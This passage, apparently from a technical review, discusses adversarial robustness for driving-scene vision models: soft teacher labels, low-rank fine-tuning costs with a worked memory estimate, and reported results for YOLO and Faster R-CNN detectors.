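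Chen (2025), in *Improving Adversarial Resilience and Efficiency in Computer Vision Models*, argues that all-or-nothing labels for ambiguous images contribute to a classifier's vulnerability, and that labels should reflect how classes relate. A teacher's answers may help because they can show these relations. For a blurred sign, a teacher might give "Speed Limit 30" a probability of 0.7 and "Speed Limit 80" 0.3. Chen also reduces training costs by filtering out inefficient examples. Both ideas concern image classifiers and would need to be tested separately on a driving network.

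Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of weights. In a low-rank update, the developer freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W. For a 512-by-512 matrix and a rank of 4, B and A together hold 4,096 numbers, or 1.6% of the 262,144 in W. If the number of trained weights fell by that ratio across a network of 100 million weights, the memory for Adam's state and the weight gradients would fall from 1.2 GB to about 20 MB.

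With ten attack steps, low-rank updates reduce computation by at most about 4%, the same limit as for a frozen model behind a filter. They therefore suit a developer who is short of memory, and they combine well with an attack that takes fewer steps.

Wu and colleagues applied rank-4 updates to the backbone and middle layers of the YOLO detector in AdROD. Training on 640-by-640 COCO images took about ten hours on one GPU. This shows that the technique is practical at the size of a driving frame, but AdROD gets its robustness from generating varied detectors, not from adversarial training. The Faster R-CNN table gives more direct evidence. With the backbone frozen, adversarial fine-tuning of the other modules kept 30.0% precision under attack, only 2.2 points less than fine-tuning everything, but clean precision was 5.2 points lower.
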